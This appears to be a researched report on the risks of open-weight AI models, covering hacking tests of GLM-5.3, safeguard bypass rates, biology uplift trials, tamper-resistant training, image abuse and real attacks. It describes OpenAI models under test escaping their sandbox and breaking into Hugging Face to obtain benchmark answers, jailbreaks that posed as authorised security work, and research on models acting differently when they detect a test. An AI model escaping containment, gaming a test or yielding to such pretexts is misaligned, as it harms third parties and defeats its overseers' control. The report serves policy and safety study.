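UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare the models' capabilities, and an ordinary customer of the American companies would get less help with such attacks than the scores suggest. If the safeguards on closed models work, the marginal risk from Kimi K3 is larger than its capability gap with the frontier models implies.

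### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, states that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise, so it must have expected the ability to develop, but not so quickly.

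The same page states that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. The tests of GLM-5.2 published in July therefore understated what its developer could build from that base model by August. Other organisations with enough computing power and skill could also train published weights further, so testing a model as released gives only a lower limit on how capable it could become.

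Anthropic published the most alarming results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Its testers reported that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, produced 56. The difference could easily be due to chance. The testers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

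Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, and the results support its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that the restriction gave defenders a head start, during which defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders, but judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do.

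Testers with no competing product agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open-weight models. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute tested it on ExploitBench, running each exploit and scoring it from 0 to 16. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports average scores of 8.34 for GLM-5.3, 5.22 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2.

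A tester who stopped after the Japanese institute's first run would have reported that GLM-5.3 was almost harmless. The model averaged only 0.61 in that run, well below its predecessor. The institute found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 flaws. It then changed three settings that governed how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and the score rose more than thirteenfold. The institute did not establish which change mattered.

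The institute also gave two reasons why its higher score might overstate the danger. It tested V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser, and the flaws were public, so the model may have seen solutions to them in training. The security firm Irregular found direct signs of such memorisation when it tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code. The model drew on code it remembered in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation inflates the scores of both kinds of model.

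Irregular's main test was closer to a real intrusion. Its 13 scenarios were based on real incidents and required a model to choose a route of attack, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment. GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview at writing single exploits, but it was still well behind the newest closed models at sustained attacks.

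Epoch AI studied whether an open-weight model can use published fixes to attack browsers. Browser makers often publish the corrected code for a flaw before the update reaches users, and attackers can use that code to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that the model worked autonomously in this controlled test and that Firefox has over 200 million users. The test did not measure whether the model can find unknown flaws. Browser makers can reduce the risk from published fixes themselves by shortening the delay before users receive them.

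Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.3 differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, combined scores into an index and found a longer lag than CAISI's four months. Anthropic's exploit test implies four or five months, because Mythos Preview dates from April. Each estimate depends on the tasks chosen, so a government planning its defences would be prudent to assume the shortest lag.

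There is much less disagreement about the safeguards. Irregular met no refusals, and AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic's bypass rates matter mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosting service, because someone who downloaded the weights could still have fine-tuned the model even if it had resisted all of Anthropic's attempts.

### Biology, and the difference between a score and uplift

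Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous malicious users could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe fine-tuning it to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking, then comparing it with other models. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance them.

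Zhang reports that on a test of practical laboratory know-how, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it tested what a hostile user might turn the model into, which is the right test for an open-weight release. Its reassurance rested partly on similar models already being public, so it is weak evidence about the total risk.

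Those scores measure how well a model answers questions. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than a similar person does without it. A model can score near expert level and still provide little uplift if its user does not know what to ask, cannot spot a wrong answer, or fails at the manual work. To measure uplift, researchers have to randomly assign people to work with or without a model.

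Several such trials used written or computer-based tasks. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet when drafting plans for acquiring biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as beginners without them. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models.

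In the most informative trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 beginners to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Their tasks together resembled part of a virologist's work. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

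That is four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have hindered the beginners slightly or more than doubled their chances. The contrast with the computer-based trials suggests that manual skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025.

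The laboratory trial used closed models, and none of these trials isolated the effect of publishing a model's weights, which would require comparing an open-weight model without refusals with a safeguarded closed one. The laboratory results are also becoming outdated, because current open-weight models are probably more capable than any the participants used. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The hacking tests don't show how capable these models are in biology, though, and AISI explicitly warns against drawing that inference.

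### Whether safeguards can survive fine-tuning

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so fine-tuning only has to undo the refusals. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep models from acquiring that knowledge by removing dangerous material from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than the unfiltered ones and performed about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, which was over ten times better than earlier methods applied after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information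 supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues report mixed results from other filtering attempts. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove material on an entire scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness. They note that Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. The *Deep Ignorance* models were far smaller than frontier models, and nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, would need much stricter filtering.

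Hacking is a harder case, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Judging by GLM-5.3, one reason may be that a model can learn to hack by practising on software and seeing what works, without a text that explains how. Biology offers no feedback that quick or cheap, so filtering will probably remain more useful there.

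Another approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer simulates attempts to fine-tune the model for harm and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that its method withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Within months, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) reported that small changes to the attack could defeat such defences. Other methods try to erase knowledge after training, but *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) reported that leading examples could be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

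*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Some defences did better than others, but none withstood every attack. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make the work too burdensome for most attackers. A safeguard that can be undone in sixteen steps of fine-tuning will deter almost nobody, whereas one that forces attackers to collect and train on hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist text might stop an amateur but not a state. Buyers and regulators would need to know how much effort it takes to remove each safeguard, but developers often don't disclose even how much training data they filtered.

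## What has been observed after models were released

### Sexual images made with open models

The clearest harm so far comes from image models. Stability AI, a British company, published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, reported in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. IWF analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The IWF also found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

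Those counts don't separate open models from closed ones, but the analysts report that offenders can legally download the software they need and generate images offline, where nobody can detect it. Some have fine-tuned models on pictures of known victims to make new images of them. The makers of the more realistic videos appear to have fine-tuned a freely available video model on abuse footage, sometimes with only a handful of clips.

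American figures are much larger and harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports from technology companies, received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. According to Bloomberg, Amazon sent the vast majority of the 2025 reports because it had found known abuse images in data gathered to train its own models. Those reports provide almost no evidence of how many images people have made with AI.

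For adult victims, the best evidence concerns the fine-tuned models. A general image model usually can't produce a likeness of a private person, so a user trains a small add-on file on photographs of that person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 of these files available to download, mainly on the sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the files depicted women. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Many of the files were clearly for sexual images, though not all, and nobody knows how many pictures people made with them.

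Civitai banned AI models made to depict real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Closed image tools have also produced this harm. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X had failed to prevent the abuse, but unlike Stability AI it could still change its tool, and in January, as regulators opened investigations, it restricted the feature for all users.

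Open weights contributed directly to the abuse of particular victims because they let offenders do the fine-tuning they need and keep the results hidden. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who argues for open models in his newsletter, Interconnects, accepts this. He wrote in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open image models were already "well past the first red line" because they make non-consensual deepfakes so easy.

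### Has anyone attacked with GLM-5.3?

Lambert is much less worried about language models and hacking. In early October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, he wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also argued that an accidental open release of Claude Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine, because he expected it to lead to more security incidents but no sudden change in the scale of the danger.

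A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He added that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, someone using the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

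Several attacks that autumn involved open-weight models, though the investigators named models other than GLM-5.3. On 25 October, an attacker took over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea by combining flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, with one in the Linux operating system. Three of the servers belonged to a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that the security firm Dream found Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with a scanning program set up to use the open-weight DeepSeek and Kimi models. Because the attacker's toolkit included both closed and open models, it is impossible to tell whether the attack depended on open weights.

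A larger campaign, which targeted more than 200 organisations, began on 17 October. The security company CrowdStrike attributes it to Vapor Panda, a hacking group linked to China. The group used ARTEX, a free program for directing many AI agents at once. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries and a break-in at a Middle Eastern interior ministry. According to Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), a human operator directed the agents, and in one intrusion the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone.

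CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the models as DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM". DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells access to the models over the internet. If the attackers were paying customers, they did not need the published weights, and DeepSeek could in principle have cut them off. If they ran the model themselves, no company could have stopped them from using it.

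Restricting model weights would leave other attack tools, such as ARTEX, in circulation. CrowdStrike reported on 7 October that an unidentified attacker had used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial institutions. In December, CyberScoop's *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026) described one person who breached three organisations in five days with open-source AI tools. He was already an experienced hacker, so the case provides little evidence of how much such tools would help a beginner.

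### Why silence is weak evidence

If GLM-5.3 had been used in a serious attack, the public might well not know. Investigators can recover malware and records of network traffic, but these rarely show which model was used, and an attacker who runs the model on their own computer has no account for the developer to inspect. Criminals were interested in this family of models. In June, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals.

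Suppose investigators have a one-in-five chance of identifying the model used in any given attack. After one serious attack with GLM-5.3, there would be an 80% chance that it had not been traced to the model. After ten such attacks, the chance that none had been traced would be about 11%, if each identification were independent. The lack of reports is therefore decent evidence against a wave of attacks but poor evidence against a few. Lambert's observation is strongest against the most dramatic forecasts, because people would have noticed a collapse of essential services even if nobody could identify the model. However, his observation covers little more than a month, and attackers may take longer than that to build new tools around a model.

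Joshua Saxe, who founded the team that tested the hacking abilities of Meta's frontier models, told ChinaTalk that nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI, so researchers have to estimate it. He thought attackers still relied mostly on deceiving people and exploiting known flaws, while defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws. He also expected governments to train open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 further for their own operations, which would be even harder to observe from outside.

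### Misuse of closed models

Developers of closed models can see misuse more easily than developers of open ones, and the best-documented case comes from a closed developer. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. It told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and it divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

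Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and warned the organisations affected. Its control over the model did not prevent the first intrusions, but it probably shortened the campaign, and it led to a public account of the attackers' methods. With a downloaded model, the attackers could have carried on until a victim noticed. But a group that loses its Claude accounts can switch to an open-weight model, so bans become less useful as those models improve.

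Later cases suggest that the safeguards on closed models remain fairly easy to bypass. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on attacks between May and August 2026. The groups used mostly Claude, with some DeepSeek models, and often persuaded the models that the work was authorised security testing. One group compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting health care in Argentina. Such weak safeguards on closed models reduce the additional risk from releasing an open one.

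CrowdStrike could see which models the four groups used only because all four had left their servers open to the internet. Vapor Panda's control server had also occasionally exposed its agents' transcripts. The sample therefore leaves out more careful attackers, who may well be the ones who run models privately, so it does not show that criminals generally prefer Claude.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

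The case that advocates of openness cite most began with closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the models' full ability, the company had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary customers.

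The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models could install software packages through an internal server. OpenAI (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident* that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke into its production database to get them. OpenAI believes the models were trying to cheat on the test.

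The intruders entered Hugging Face through a dataset rigged to run commands on the machine that processed it. From there they collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The security team then turned to commercial AI models for help making sense of more than 17,000 recorded events.

The models' filters blocked the requests because the team had to submit the attacker's real commands and code to analyse the attack, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and did in hours what it said would usually take days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), using its own machines also kept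 the stolen credentials and the attack data within the company.

When Hugging Face published that account on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it, or even whether the model was open or closed. OpenAI publicly disclosed this five days later. Since a victim with full logs and skilled staff could not identify the model, the lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that it has not been used in any.

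The Hugging Face break-in is solid evidence that an open-weight model can help defenders when a closed one refuses. GLM-5.2 was good enough to help even though it was some months behind the frontier. But the model didn't detect the break-in, as far as Hugging Face's account shows, and the company fixed the flaws and rebuilt its systems by ordinary means. Hugging Face also has computing power and expertise that a hospital or a small firm would lack.

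After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a trusted-access programme that, The Record reports, lets it use OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters. The investigation might have gone just as well without open weights if Hugging Face had had this access beforehand, although it would have had to send the attack data to an outside supplier. Such programmes work for organisations that apply before they need help, but a company facing its first serious break-in may not have applied. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model ready that they can run themselves, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

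### Research that used the weights

In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) argues from the break-in that outsiders urgently need to study how such behaviour arises, and that the necessary training experiments "can only happen on open models". Recent research supports a weaker version of this claim.

One example is research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that some models trained to write insecure code went on to praise tyrants or recommend violence. Its main results came from GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune on its servers. To find out what changes inside such a model, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used an open-weight Qwen model in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared the model's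 internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning and found a single direction, a pattern of numbers, associated with the bad behaviour. Removing this pattern from other versions of the model, fine-tuned on different data, largely restored good behaviour.

OpenAI's researchers reached a similar result inside GPT-4o at about the same time, so the discovery did not require published weights. But few outsiders could have checked OpenAI's result, while anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the Qwen experiment.

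A second example is models that behave better when they recognise a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained an open-weight Nvidia model to write code differently whenever it detected an evaluation. When they added a pattern of numbers to its internal activity as it ran, the model behaved as it would in ordinary use, even when shown an obvious sign of a test. Anthropic had recently tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An ordinary customer could not run either experiment through a chat interface.

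Arranged access might have served as well as open release, depending on how deep it went. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that arranged access can work if it includes the model's internals. It may even work better than an open release, because it can include the training data, which most developers of open-weight models withhold.

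Arranged access has a weakness, because the developer picks the researchers and often the question. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and they agreed to publish the terms of their work. Lambert wants the prompts and the details of the models made public as well, so that people who weren't invited can judge whether OpenAI in effect encouraged the hacking. Researchers don't need the developer's permission to study a model with open weights. But the Qwen and Nvidia models in these experiments were well behind the frontier, so the experiments support publishing moderately capable models more strongly than publishing the most capable ones.

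### From single cases to rates

Case reports can show that a use is possible. People have used Stable Diffusion and its successors to make abuse images, spies have used Claude for espionage, and a company has used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. Estimating how common these uses are would require knowing how many people tried them and how many attacks or investigations involved no AI. Nobody collects those figures systematically. The existing reports come from companies that notice misuse of their own products and from security firms that sell protection, and both choose what to publish.

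The effect of openness is even harder to isolate, because it requires guessing what the same person would have done without the weights. A hacking group that already uses Claude has a substitute for an open model, while an offender who wants to fine-tune a model on photographs of a particular child has no close substitute among the mainstream closed tools.

Saxe proposes funding an organisation that would track how attackers and defenders use AI and build statistical models of what it can't observe. He says donors are willing to pay for it and the difficulty is finding someone to run it.
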